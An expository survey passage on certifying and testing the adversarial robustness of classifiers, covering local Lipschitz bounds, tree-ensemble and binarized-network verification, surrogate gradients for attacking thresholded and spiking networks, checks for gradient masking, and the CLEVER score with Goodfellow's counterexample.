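The last row shows the best of three runs, which averaged 54.0%. Most of the gain came from training with the local bound, since applying that bound to the already trained BCP network raised its certified accuracy only from 51.3% to 51.8%. The adversarially trained network resisted the attack best, but its bound was thousands of times too large to certify any image.

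### Tighter slope ranges and fewer kinks

Huang and colleagues' method removes neurons that are always off but treats a neuron that is always on as if its slope could be anything from 0 to 1. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) gives each neuron its own range of slopes. For example, a tanh neuron whose input lies between 1 and 2 has a slope between 0.07 and 0.42, compared with the general range of 0 to 1.

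Their method starts from LipSDP, which combines all the layers in one large semidefinite program, an optimization over matrices that must have no negative eigenvalues. They split it into small problems solved one layer at a time:

1. Use the layers handled so far to bound each neuron's Lipschitz constant with respect to the input.
2. Multiply this by the neighbourhood's radius to find how far the neuron's input can move.
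3. Find the smallest and largest slopes over that range.
4. Use these slopes in the small problem for this layer and pass the result to the next.

The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of layers, and the method gives a proven upper bound on sensitivity when distance is Euclidean. The experiments included 20 random ReLU networks with 5 to 25 layers and 10 to 60 neurons per layer, over neighbourhoods of radius 1. Xu and Sivaranjani report speedups of several orders of magnitude over older semidefinite methods.

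As the neighbourhood shrinks, the bound approaches the norm of the gradient at the neighbourhood's centre. This is to be expected for a ReLU network, because no neuron can switch in a small enough neighbourhood, so the network is linear there.

The proof holds only if the slope ranges are correct. The general rule in Step 3 is correct, but the published formula for tanh takes the largest slope from whichever end of the range is closer to zero. For a range from −1 to 2, it gives 0.42, but the largest slope is 1, at zero. A program that used this formula could return a false bound.

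In *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, Han and Kim (2025) change the network instead of the bound. Most of the looseness in bounds for ReLU networks comes from neurons whose input range includes zero, because the bound must allow for both slopes. Linearity grafting replaces some of these ReLUs with straight lines and then continues adversarial training. They choose neurons with a wide input range and a large weight to the next layer.

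They tested a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ changes of up to 2/255, checking the first 1,000 test images with a separate verification program:

| Training | Reported local Lipschitz constant | Clean accuracy | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 65.95 | 80.1% | 36.7% |
| Certified (interval-based) | 20.82 | 61.5% | 49.5% |
| Adversarial with grafting | 16.63 | 71.1% | 52.0% |

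Grafting had a much larger effect on a network with 17 million parameters, where verified accuracy rose from 0.2% to 51.4% while clean accuracy fell from 89.6% to 68.9%. Newer certified training did better on the small network, reaching 57.0% and 58.3% verified accuracy with about 71% clean accuracy. But it took about three hours, compared with 39 minutes for a version of grafting that reached 51.6%.

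On the small network, it made little difference which neurons Han and Kim replaced. Choosing those with the lowest scores instead of the highest gave a constant of 17.49 and 51.7% verified accuracy, a difference of three images. The choice mattered more on the 17-million-parameter network. Without the extra training techniques behind the 51.4% figure, Han and Kim's selection reached 32.3% verified accuracy, compared with 9.4% for an earlier grafting method's selection.

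Han and Kim also state that replacing such a ReLU with a line of slope at most 1 never increases the local Lipschitz constant. This is false in general. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0, so its constant is 0. Replacing the first ReLU with x/2 gives slopes of ½ and −½, so the constant rises to ½. Their experiments still show that grafting can help, but each grafted network needs its own check.

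### Searching the cells of a tree ensemble

A decision tree has no useful gradient, but its leaves divide the input space into boxes. For a single tree, the exact distance from x to a label change is the distance to the nearest box with a different label. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2019) shows how to find this distance in time proportional to the size of the tree.

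An ensemble adds the values of several trees, so what matters is which leaves an input can reach at the same time. Suppose the label is positive when the sum of two trees is positive. Tree A gives +2 if x₁ ≤ 0.5 and −1 otherwise. Tree B gives −1.5 if x₁ ≤ 0.3. Otherwise it gives +2 if x₂ ≤ 0.8 and −1 if x₂ is larger. At the input (0.4, 0.6) the sum is 4. These are all the pairs of leaves, with distances in ℓ∞:

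| Leaf of tree A | Leaf of tree B | Sum | Distance from (0.4, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ 0.5 | x₁ > 0.3, x₂ ≤ 0.8 | 4 | 0 |
| x₁ ≤ 0.5 | x₁ ≤ 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| x₁ > 0.5 | x₁ > 0.3, x₂ ≤ 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 |
| x₁ ≤ 0.5 | x₁ > 0.3, x₂ > 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| x₁ > 0.5 | x₁ > 0.3, x₂ > 0.8 | −2 | 0.2 |
| x₁ > 0.5 | x₁ ≤ 0.3 | −2.5 | Impossible |

The label first changes at a distance of 0.2. Taking the worst leaf of each tree separately would certify only 0.1, because beyond that distance tree A's output can fall to −1 and tree B's to −1.5. No input can produce both values, since x₁ would have to be both above 0.5 and at most 0.3.

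With more trees, Chen and colleagues draw a graph with a node for every leaf whose box touches the neighbourhood and an edge between any two leaves whose boxes overlap. If every two boxes in a group overlap, they all share a point, which is not true of shapes in general. Each possible output of K trees therefore corresponds to a clique, a set of K nodes that are all joined to one another. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) uses the same graph.

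An exact search of K trees with d inputs and at most n leaves each takes time of order n^K or (2Kn)^d, whichever is smaller. With 100 trees of 64 leaves and two inputs, (2Kn)^d is about 160 million, so the search is easy for a computer even though n^K is 64¹⁰⁰. With hundreds of inputs, both quantities are too large for the search to be practical, and the general problem is NP-complete.

For large ensembles, Chen and colleagues search small groups of trees exactly and add up the worst value from each group. This gives a valid certificate that improves as the groups grow, so one can stop at any time. On an ensemble of 200 trees trained to resist attacks on handwritten digits, the method verified 78% of test images for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.2, taking 12.6 seconds per image compared with about ten minutes for an exact integer program.

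### Binarized networks as logic problems

In a binarized network, the weights and activations are all 1 or −1, so exact verification becomes a problem in logic. A neuron with n inputs and bias b outputs the sign of its weighted sum plus b. If k inputs match their weights, this total is 2k − n + b, so the neuron outputs 1 when k is at least (n − b)/2. Each neuron can therefore be written as a logical condition that at least a certain number of its inputs match their weights.

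*Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017) translates the whole network exactly into a Boolean formula. A SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, can then check whether any allowed input changes the label. If the solver proves that none does, the network is robust in that neighbourhood. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) develops this approach further.

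The translation also works in reverse, which makes the problem hard. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) uses the neuron sign(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 2), which outputs −1 only when all three inputs are −1, so it computes "x₁ or x₂ or x₃". Combining such neurons reproduces any formula made of "or" clauses joined by "and". Deciding whether some input makes a binarized network output 1 is therefore NP-complete.

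### A growth function in place of a Lipschitz constant

Cell search works only on models whose structure can be enumerated. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) replaces the Lipschitz constant with a growth function, which can describe jumps in any model. The growth function Δ(z, t) is the most the loss can rise when example z moves by at most t. For a loss with Lipschitz constant L, it is at most Lt. For a hard threshold, it is zero until t reaches the distance to the jump and then steps up, so it stays finite even though no Lipschitz constant exists.

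The certificate bounds the worst expected loss over a set of distributions, which is a different worst case from the one considered so far. The set contains every distribution within Wasserstein distance ε of the data, for the simplest version of that distance. An adversary may therefore move examples by different amounts, as long as the average distance is at most ε. It can leave most examples alone and move a few of them farther than ε.

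Chu takes the largest growth function over the dataset and finds the lowest concave curve that lies on or above it. The height of this curve at ε is an upper bound on the rise in expected loss. The curve must be concave because an adversary can split the budget to reach any average of two points on the growth function.

Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and every example is 0.05 from a label change. The growth function jumps from 0 to 1 at t = 0.05, and the lowest concave curve above it rises in a straight line to 1 at t = 0.05 and then stays flat. For ε = 0.01, the certificate is therefore 0.2. The adversary can reach this by moving a fifth of the examples by 0.05 each. If each example could instead move by at most 0.01, no label would change.

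The certificate is looser when examples differ, because it uses the largest growth function for all of them. If half the examples are 0.05 from a label change and the other half are 0.5 away, an average budget of 0.05 gives a certificate of 1. The adversary can flip the nearer half using 0.025 of that budget and a tenth of the other half using the rest, so the true worst case is 0.55.

For a single example with its own limit on movement, Δ is already the exact answer, and using the concave curve instead can only loosen the bound. Computing Δ for a neural network is as hard as finding the worst change in the neighbourhood. Chu therefore proposes an adversarial score, which is looser but can be calculated layer by layer.

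## Replacing a threshold with a usable derivative

Intervals and cell searches give valid bounds for classifiers with thresholds, but on large networks the bounds are often loose and the searches slow. A faster method, which doesn't prove a bound, runs the classifier with its thresholds in place, then computes the gradient using the slope of a smoother function as a substitute for each threshold's derivative. The resulting gradient points towards nearby inputs where the output may change, even where the true gradient is zero.

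### True outputs and borrowed slopes

Suppose a classifier rounds its input to r(x) and then computes a score f(r(x)). By the chain rule, its gradient is the gradient of f multiplied by the slope of r, which is zero except at the jumps. Over distances much longer than a rounding step, however, r(x) rises about as fast as x does. Treating its slope as 1 gives

∇[f(r(x))] ≈ ∇f(u), evaluated at u = r(x).

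The straight-through estimator runs the network on the rounded input and uses the gradient there as if it were the gradient at x. Its main use is training networks with binary weights or activations. *SURGE* (2026), which presents a method for such training, traces the idea to Rosenblatt's 1957 perceptron algorithm.

For a binary activation, sign(z), a common substitute for the derivative is 1 when z is between −1 and 1 and 0 elsewhere, so no gradient passes through neurons far from their threshold. A soft threshold uses the slope of a steep sigmoid, σ(kz), which peaks at k/4 on the threshold and falls toward 0 on both sides.

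Thermometer encoding needs one substitute per entry. With l levels, entry k is 1 if the pixel x is greater than k/l, and Athalye and colleagues replaced it with a clipped ramp:

min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1).

Their paper states that rounding this ramp down gives the true entry, but the ramp has to be rounded up. For example, at x = 0.66 with ten levels, the first ramp equals 0.56 and the true entry is 1.

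The ramp's slope is 1 for every entry that is on and 0 for the rest. At x = 0.66, the pixel's gradient is therefore the sum of the gradients of its first six entries. The seventh, which would switch first if the pixel became brighter, contributes nothing. The substitute is crude, but it was good enough to change the conclusion about thermometer encoding.

Athalye and colleagues call the general method backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. For each layer whose derivative is missing or unhelpful, one picks a rough differentiable approximation, then uses the true layer to compute the output and the approximation to compute the derivative. Each step is slightly wrong, so a search usually needs more steps than it would with exact gradients.

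Using the approximation in both directions made the search many times less effective against thermometer encoding, and completely ineffective against a defence that cleans images before classifying them. A likely reason is that a network trained on 0s and 1s behaves differently when it receives a value such as 0.56, so the search explores a different classifier from the one under test.

### The thermometer-encoding result

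Buckman and colleagues proposed thermometer encoding in 2018 to make networks less linear, since Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed linearity for adversarial examples. They tested it on CIFAR-10 photographs, with changes of up to 0.031 per pixel (about 8/255), using an attack they had designed for discrete inputs. Athalye and colleagues repeated the test with the ramps:

| Model | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy with substitute derivatives |
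|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, ordinary training | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding, adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

The first model's accuracy had already fallen to 1% at half that radius, so the encoding alone gave no measurable protection. The original figure was 50% because the attack was weak.

The second model did worse than an adversarially trained network without the encoding, which kept about 50% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the attack used in training, which was too weak to produce the most harmful images, so the model never learned to resist them.

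In the original evaluation, altered images made on a separate network reduced the second model's accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access to the model left it at 80%. This was already a warning sign, because an attacker with more information should do at least as well.

Substitutes also worked against simpler defences that alter photographs before classification. The best of five such transformations had kept more than 60% accuracy in the original tests, but Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0%. For two of the five, JPEG compression and rounding to fewer colour levels, they used the identity function as the substitute. Against a defence that redraws handwritten digits with a generative network, however, their substitute succeeded on only 45% of images. It is unclear whether the other 55% were robust or the substitute was poor.

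### Why a substitute gives no bound

If a classifier rounds a pixel x to the nearest of eight levels, r(x), and its score is 7r(x), then each step up a level adds 1 to the score. The straight-through gradient is 7 everywhere.

| Pixel | Change | Predicted change in score | True change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000 | +0.050 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.070 | +0.002 | 0.014 | 1 |

The prediction is too large in the first row and about 70 times too small in the second. A curvature limit on the substitute would not help, because it limits how fast the substitute changes, not how far it is from the true score.

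The size of a substitute gradient also depends partly on the choice of substitute. Doubling k in a soft threshold doubles its slope at the threshold without changing any output of the classifier. A small substitute gradient is therefore even weaker evidence of robustness than a small true gradient.

A substitute derivative can still give a direction to test on the true classifier. As with any attack, this test can give an upper bound on the distance to the nearest label change, but not a lower bound.

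### Recovering a bound when the input is rounded

Suppose a classifier applies a function f after r, which rounds each coordinate to a multiple of 1/c. Unlike most thresholds, rounding keeps its output close to its input, so if f is Lipschitz, we can bound the sensitivity of the whole classifier.

1. Rounding moves each coordinate by less than 1/c, and by at most half that if it rounds to the nearest level.
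2. The rounding errors at two inputs therefore differ by less than 1/c in each coordinate. If x and x + δ differ by at most ε in every coordinate, r(x) and r(x + δ) differ by less than ε + 1/c.
3. The change in f is at most its Lipschitz constant L times this distance:

|f(r(x + δ)) − f(r(x))| ≤ L(ε + 1/c).

L must be computed in the largest-coordinate norm, ℓ∞, over a region that contains the rounded inputs. The neighbourhood of radius ε + 1/c around x contains them, but the one of radius ε may not. Euclidean distance would make the bound much looser, because rounding can change all n coordinates at once and the extra term becomes √n/c. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, that term is 0.22 with 8-bit rounding and 7.9 with 3-bit rounding.

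The ℓ∞ bound can be tightened a little. Two rounded coordinates always differ by a whole number of steps, and that number is at most cε rounded up. For ε = 8/255, the two versions give:

| | 8-bit rounding (c = 255) | 3-bit rounding (c = 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one step | 0.004 | 0.143 |
| Bound from ε + 1/c | 0.035 L | 0.174 L |
| Bound from whole steps | 0.031 L | 0.143 L |
| Bound without rounding | 0.031 L | 0.031 L |

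Eight-bit rounding barely loosens the bound, and doesn't loosen the tighter version at all, because 8/255 is exactly eight steps. Three-bit rounding makes the bound about five times looser. If the margin at the rounded input is 0.5 and L is 5, the score can change by at most 0.18 with 8-bit rounding, so the label is safe. With 3-bit rounding the limit is 0.87, or 0.71 in the tighter version. Both exceed the margin, so neither version certifies the label.

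The straight-through gradient can be part of this proof. If f is smooth, the earlier bound from a gradient and a curvature constant applies to f, starting from r(x) and allowing a step of ε + 1/c:

change ≤ b(ε + 1/c) + β(ε + 1/c)²/2.

Here b is the dual norm of the straight-through gradient, ∇f at r(x). This gradient is exact for f but approximate for the rounded classifier, and the extra 1/c accounts for the difference.

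The same argument applies to rounding inside the network, with ε replaced by a limit on how far that layer's inputs can move. The argument fails for thermometer encoding, because an entry jumps from 0 to 1 no matter how many levels there are.

### Spiking networks and the width of the substitute

A spiking neuron outputs 1 when its potential v, the running total of its weighted inputs, reaches a threshold V, and 0 otherwise. Training such a network already requires a substitute for the slope of this step, and a common choice is a triangle centred on the threshold:

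slope = max(0, γ − |v − V|)/γ².

The triangle peaks at 1/γ and is zero when v is more than γ from the threshold. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) describes the trade-off in choosing the width. If the substitute is too narrow, most neurons have a slope of zero and the gradient vanishes. If it is too wide, neurons that are unlikely to switch dominate the gradient, which then no longer follows the loss.

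Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, measured how much the choice of substitute derivative affects an attack. They attacked one spiking image classifier, which had a clean accuracy of 89.5%, with a single gradient step of 8/255, and changed only the substitute between attacks.

| Substitute used by the attack | Accuracy left |
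|---|---|
| Identity (straight-through) | 88.8% |
| Triangle, γ = 0.25 | 84.0% |
| Triangle, γ = 0.5 | 54.9% |
| Triangle, γ = 1 (used in training) | 54.8% |
| Triangle, γ = 2 | 68.0% |
| Triangle, γ = 3 | 75.7% |
| Best single substitute, an exponential curve | 50.4% |
| All 19 substitutes, counting any success | 41.1% |

The identity is a good substitute for fine rounding, but it made this network look almost immune. Combining the substitutes lowered accuracy by another nine points, so different substitutes found harmful changes for different images. The 41.1% figure is only an upper limit on the network's accuracy under the worst changes of this size, since a twentieth substitute or a longer search could lower it.

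*Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* substitutes a bell curve for the threshold's derivative. The curve is as wide as the spread of the network's neuron potentials and is shifted slightly above the threshold. Without the shift, the curve is the slope of the step averaged over random changes in the potential. On one CIFAR-10 network, a single-step attack of 8/255 succeeded on 27% of images with a narrow rectangle as the substitute, 52% with the substitute used in training and 80% with the bell curve.

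Taking more steps closed the gap on that network, where the training substitute reached 99.8% and the bell curve 100%. On an adversarially trained version the gap stayed wide, with the training substitute at 28% and the bell curve at 62%. A poor substitute can therefore distort results most for the networks that researchers present as robust.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, also argue that vanishing substitute gradients make robustness tests unreliable, and propose a substitute whose sharpness adapts. In an example of the problem from *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025), one family of undefended spiking networks scored about as well under attack as several published defences. The paper links this to gradients that are mostly zero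 and treats the zeros as a possible source of robustness, but the scores would be the same if the zeros only kept the attack from finding harmful changes.

Some defences shrink the substitute gradient on purpose. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MPD-SGR*, penalize the share of neurons whose potentials fall within the triangle. If potentials follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, measured from the threshold, this share is

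Φ((μ + γ)/σ) − Φ((μ − γ)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With γ and σ both equal to 1, moving the mean from 1 below the threshold to 2 below it cuts the share from 48% to 16%.

Jiang and colleagues justify the penalty with Qin and colleagues' inequality, which bounds the change in loss by a gradient term plus a remainder. The penalty acts on a substitute for the gradient term and does not constrain the remainder. With a hard threshold, the true gradient is zero, so the remainder must account for the entire change in loss.

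The penalty may still help, because a neuron farther from its threshold needs a larger change to switch. But it also removes the slopes that a gradient attack follows. Without adversarial training, their CIFAR-10 network kept 20.6% accuracy under the projected gradient attack, compared with 8.6% for the best earlier method they included. They report gains with several substitutes, so the improvement is less likely to be only gradient masking, though a gradient-free test would be stronger evidence.

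No substitute derivative is correct, because the threshold's true derivative is zero. *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (2024) calls surrogate gradient learning a heuristic and contrasts it with networks whose neurons fire at random, where the expected output has a real gradient. *SURGE* trains a second, full-precision branch to correct the straight-through gradient, but its theory measures the error against an ideal gradient that it assumes exists and cannot observe. *SURGE* trains better binary networks, reaching 62.0% accuracy on the ImageNet photograph collection. This is evidence that the corrected gradient is useful for training, but little evidence about whether it measures sensitivity to the input.

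### Mismatched gradients and forward jumps

A substitute can fail because its slope is wrong, or because the classifier's output jumps even though the slope is reasonable. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) separates these problems in a classifier that has both.

The classifier works in two stages. A conventional classifier first assigns each image in a batch to a class. The second stage averages the features of the images in each class to get a prototype, mixes it with a stored prototype for the same class, and labels each image by the nearest mixture. The first stage makes a hard choice of the top class, but the gradient uses the softmax probabilities instead.

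Suppose an image has probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 for two classes, and a small change reverses them. The softmax values move by 0.02, but the hard assignment moves by 1, and the image's features leave one prototype and join another. The slope of the softmax doesn't reflect the size of this jump. A better slope can reduce that mismatch, but the jump itself is a property of the classifier, so the gradient from one step of a search would still be a poor guide to the next.

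Making the assignment smooth doesn't solve the problem if the smooth version is nearly as steep as the hard one. Wang notes that a softmax with a very low temperature is differentiable but almost a hard choice, and is just as difficult for a gradient attack. An early version of the classifier used only the batch prototypes and seemed robust, but altered images made using the first-stage classifier fooled it.

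Wang therefore searches for harmful changes on two easier models and tests every candidate on the real system. One model is the first-stage classifier, and the other is a version of the full system that uses softmax probabilities throughout. Wang then runs a gradient-free attack and reports the lowest accuracy from any test. The softmax version uses a smooth model in both the forward and backward passes, which had worked poorly for Athalye and colleagues, but here it supplements the other searches.

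Under this protocol, adding the second stage to existing robust models raised their accuracy under attack by 0.4 to 5.6 percentage points. These gains are smaller than the nine-point difference between the best single substitute and all 19 in Schmolli and colleagues' test, so a better search might remove them.

*Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) traces the jumps in a spiking network's forward pass to neurons whose potentials are close to the threshold, since small disturbances easily change whether they fire. It proposes moving potentials away from the threshold and making firing random, so that the probability of a spike changes gradually.

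A mismatch can also occur without a threshold. Some defences use a diffusion model, a network that removes noise from images, to clean each input before classifying it. This step has a derivative, but computing it takes a lot of time and memory. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) describes the usual shortcut, which treats the cleaning step as the identity when computing the gradient. An attack that fails with this shortcut might still succeed with the exact gradient.

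### Checking for a misleading gradient

A finite difference estimates a slope by evaluating the classifier a distance s on either side of x and dividing the change by 2s. For the score 7r(x) at x = 0.07, it gives 0 when s is 0.001, 50 when s is 0.01 and 10 when s is 0.05. A smooth function would give nearly the same estimate for every small s. Estimates that grow as s shrinks and then drop to zero suggest a nearby jump.

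In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) ran this check on a defence that passes images through randomly chosen filters. They compared a straight-through gradient with finite differences at steps of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, along ten random directions per image. Several step sizes are a good precaution, but an ImageNet photograph typically has about 150,000 input values, so ten directions can easily miss the few that matter.

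Finite differences mostly show whether the program computes the local derivative correctly, and a correct derivative can still be uninformative. At a flat point short of a threshold, or where a probability has rounded to exactly 1, finite differences and the computed gradient are both zero. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* (2025) compared the two in networks of up to 50 layers and took their agreement as evidence against masking, but the comparison can't show that. The paper's second check was more relevant. The networks contain a function that sets small values to zero and shrinks the rest, and the second check replaced that function's slope with 1 in the attack. Robustness stayed about the same.

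Gradient-free attacks search using only the classifier's scores. The Square Attack, for example, tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. If gradient-free attacks do better than gradient attacks, that is one of the signs of masking described earlier. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) found the opposite for its defence, which kept 81.8% accuracy under the Square Attack and 76.6% under AutoAttack.

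A gradient attack that beats a gradient-free one is reassuring only if the gradient-free attack is strong. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* estimated most of its slopes from 16 random samples, although each image had 784 pixels. An attack using such noisy estimates may do worse than a gradient attack even when the gradient is poor. Close agreement between two strong, different attacks is more convincing. *DIGN* (2026), a defence that combines noise with a filter, kept 75.8% accuracy under an attack that treated the filter as the identity and 75.7% under a Square Attack with 5,000 queries per image. Even so, both attacks could have missed the same harmful changes.

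Increasing the radius ε tests how well the attack searches. Under a competent attack, accuracy can't rise with ε and should reach zero when changes are unlimited. Mahmood and colleagues saw accuracy rise with ε on VGG-16, another of their ballot classifiers.

The way results are recorded can hide this sign. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), a study of quantum attention models, required that the loss found by its attack never fall as the radius grew. But at each radius it recorded the best result from that radius or any smaller one, so the recorded loss could not fall and the check could not fail. It kept the results of the separate searches as well, and in 5 of 40 the loss fell at some point. The study also required the attack to succeed at a radius of 3, twenty times the largest radius it reported on. Success at that distance shows that the search can work somewhere, but a nearby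 jump could still send it in the wrong direction at the smaller radius.

A model can pass both the gradient-free and the large-radius checks and still have misleading gradients. Gomes tested Feature Scatter, a published CIFAR-10 defence. At a radius of 8/255, it kept 67.5% accuracy under the projected gradient attack and 67% under a gradient-free attack. Unlimited changes reduced its accuracy to zero. But AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 39% at 8/255.

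## Estimating the steepest gradient by sampling

All of these checks depend on how well an attack searches. Weng and colleagues wanted a measure of robustness that needs no attack and still runs on large networks. Their CLEVER score (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) uses the safe radius derived earlier, the margin divided by the steepest gradient in the neighbourhood, but estimates that gradient from random points instead of using a proven limit.

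### From sampled gradients to a score

For an input x, a rival class and a neighbourhood of radius R, Weng and colleagues compute the score in five steps:

1. Draw 1,024 points uniformly at random from the neighbourhood.
2. At each point, compute the gradient of the margin function g by backpropagation and take its dual norm.
3. Keep only the largest of the 1,024 norms. Repeat with new points until there are 500 such batch maxima.
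4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima. This distribution has a highest possible value, a, and gives a maximum below y the probability exp(−((a − y)/s)^k) for y less than a. The fit chooses a, the scale s and the shape k that make the observed maxima most likely.
5. Take a as the estimate of the steepest gradient. The score is g(x)/a or R, whichever is smaller.

To cover every rival class, one repeats this for each and keeps the smallest score.

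The largest of the 512,000 sampled norms could also serve as an estimate of the steepest gradient, but it can't exceed the true value and may fall below it. The fit is meant to correct this by estimating the upper limit from how the batch maxima cluster below it.

Sampling gradients works much better than sampling pairs of points and measuring the slope between them, a method Wood and Zhang proposed in 1996 for functions of one variable. With thousands of inputs, the slope along a random line reflects only a small part of the gradient. On a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 photographs, with a random rival class, an attack needed an average Euclidean change of 0.37, while the average CLEVER score was 0.15 and the pairwise method gave 2.5.

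The computation is slow but feasible. On Inception-v3, a large network for ImageNet photographs, one batch took 8.9 seconds on a single graphics card, so 500 batches take more than an hour for each pair of image and rival class. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave about the same score as 500.

They used R = 5 in all their experiments, and this choice affects the result. In the sigmoid example, g(x) = σ(x) − ½ at x = 5, sampling would cover the interval from 0 to 10 and give the steepest slope, 0.25, almost exactly. The score would be 2.0, although we can prove a radius of 3.4 by using a smaller neighbourhood.

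With one input, 512,000 samples are very unlikely to miss a steep region, but they can easily miss one when the input is a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface, so half the samples are more than 4.998 from the image. That distance is spread over so many directions that a sample typically moves only about 0.09 in any one of them. The chance that even one of the 512,000 samples moves 0.5 in a particular harmful direction is below 1%, whereas an attack can move directly in that direction by following the gradient.

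### What the extrapolation assumes

A theorem about maxima, similar to the central limit theorem for averages, justifies Step 4. As n grows, the largest of n independent draws from the same distribution, shifted and rescaled by amounts that depend on n, may approach a limiting distribution. If that limit is not a single fixed value, it belongs to one of three families: Gumbel, Fréchet or reverse Weibull. Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull because the gradient of a Lipschitz function is bounded, and only that family has a finite upper endpoint.

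Random sampling guarantees independence, but the theorem also requires that a limit exist, which is not guaranteed. The theorem describes very large batches, so it doesn't establish whether 1,024 points are enough. Even if the gradient is bounded, the maxima may not follow the reverse Weibull family. If values near the upper bound are rare enough, the maxima follow the Gumbel family, which has no finite endpoint to use as an estimate of the steepest gradient.

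For ReLU networks, the required limit does not exist. Weng and colleagues prove that the gradient norm of a network with one hidden layer takes only finitely many values, because the gradient is constant on each linear piece. A network with two inputs and three hidden neurons, for example, has at most seven pieces. Once the batches are large enough, every batch maximum equals the highest value and there is nothing to extrapolate. With smaller batches, the samples may miss the highest value entirely. If the steepest piece fills one ten-millionth of the neighbourhood, 512,000 samples have about a 5% chance of hitting it, and if they miss, they provide no information about its gradient.

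Weng and colleagues checked the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the gap between observed data and a proposed distribution. In every network they tested, the reverse Weibull passed for at least 93% of images. This is evidence that the curve describes the batch maxima, but weaker evidence about the endpoint, which is higher than every observed value.

### Comparing the score with attacks and exact constants

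If an attack succeeds at a distance smaller than the score, the score is too high to be a safe radius. Weng and colleagues compared scores with the distances found by Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest harmful change. The Euclidean score exceeded the attack's distance for at most 4% of images on two of the three ImageNet networks, and for 15% to 25% on Inception-v3, depending on the rival class. With ℓ∞ distance, no score exceeded the attack's distance. These are minimum error rates, since a better attack could find more scores that are too high.

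The averages also show some large errors. For a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, the average score against the runner-up class was 0.60, but the attack needed an average change of only 0.26.

Weng and colleagues also suggested that the score indicates which networks are more robust. Their results against all rival classes, in Euclidean distance, support this better for CIFAR-10 than for the handwritten digits of MNIST:

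| Network | CLEVER, MNIST | Attack distance, MNIST | CLEVER, CIFAR-10 | Attack distance, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 0.82 | 1.11 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Convolutional | 0.72 | 1.50 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Convolutional, distilled | 0.87 | 1.55 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Convolutional, clipped ReLU | 0.83 | 1.34 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

Distillation here means retraining a network on its own softened probabilities. On CIFAR-10, the score and the attack distance differ only in which network they rank first. On MNIST, the plain convolutional network has the lowest score but the second-highest attack distance. This disagreement doesn't prove that the score is wrong, because the attack distances are not the true distances, but it is a reason to doubt the score as a guide for choosing between networks.

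Comparisons with exact Lipschitz constants avoid this ambiguity. In Jordan and Dimakis' tests on handwritten digits, CLEVER's estimate was 37% too low, which makes the resulting radius about 1.6 times too large. The sampled maximum without extrapolation was 42% too low, so CLEVER's extrapolation corrected little of the error. On synthetic data, the extrapolation overcorrected, changing an estimate that was 33% too low into one that was 28% too high.

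*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compares CLEVER with a method that encloses the true constant in an interval and allows for rounding errors. On small networks with a single input, CLEVER was about 1% too low on average. But at one point in the training of a 3,000-neuron network, it estimated a steepest slope of about 127 when the true value was 2.4. Nothing in CLEVER's output distinguished this error from a real jump in steepness. The overestimate would have made the score far too small, a safe but misleading error.

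### Rounding that hides every gradient

Goodfellow raised a more basic objection in 2018: "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Goodfellow showed that gradient masking can defeat CLEVER just as it defeats attacks. The counterexample starts with any fragile classifier and rounds each input coordinate before the classifier receives it:

h(x) = ceil(cx)/c,

where ceil rounds up to a whole number and c is the number of steps between 0 and 1. The function h is a staircase. A random point has zero probability of landing exactly on a jump, so every sampled gradient is zero. CLEVER then treats the classifier as constant, and the score rises to its cap, R.

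The classifier is as fragile as before. With c = 255, h doesn't change an ordinary 8-bit image, because every pixel is already on a step. Any harmful image stored in 8 bits therefore still works.

CLEVER is meant only for Lipschitz functions, and a staircase is not Lipschitz. Goodfellow anticipated this objection and replaced each jump with a short, steep ramp. The new function has a finite Lipschitz constant, so it meets CLEVER's condition. As the ramps become narrower, the chance that any point in a finite sample lands on one shrinks towards zero.

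Goodfellow added that, because of the finite precision described earlier, no useful classifier on a computer strictly meets CLEVER's condition. A saturated sigmoid inside a network can have the same effect as the staircase, because its gradient rounds to zero.

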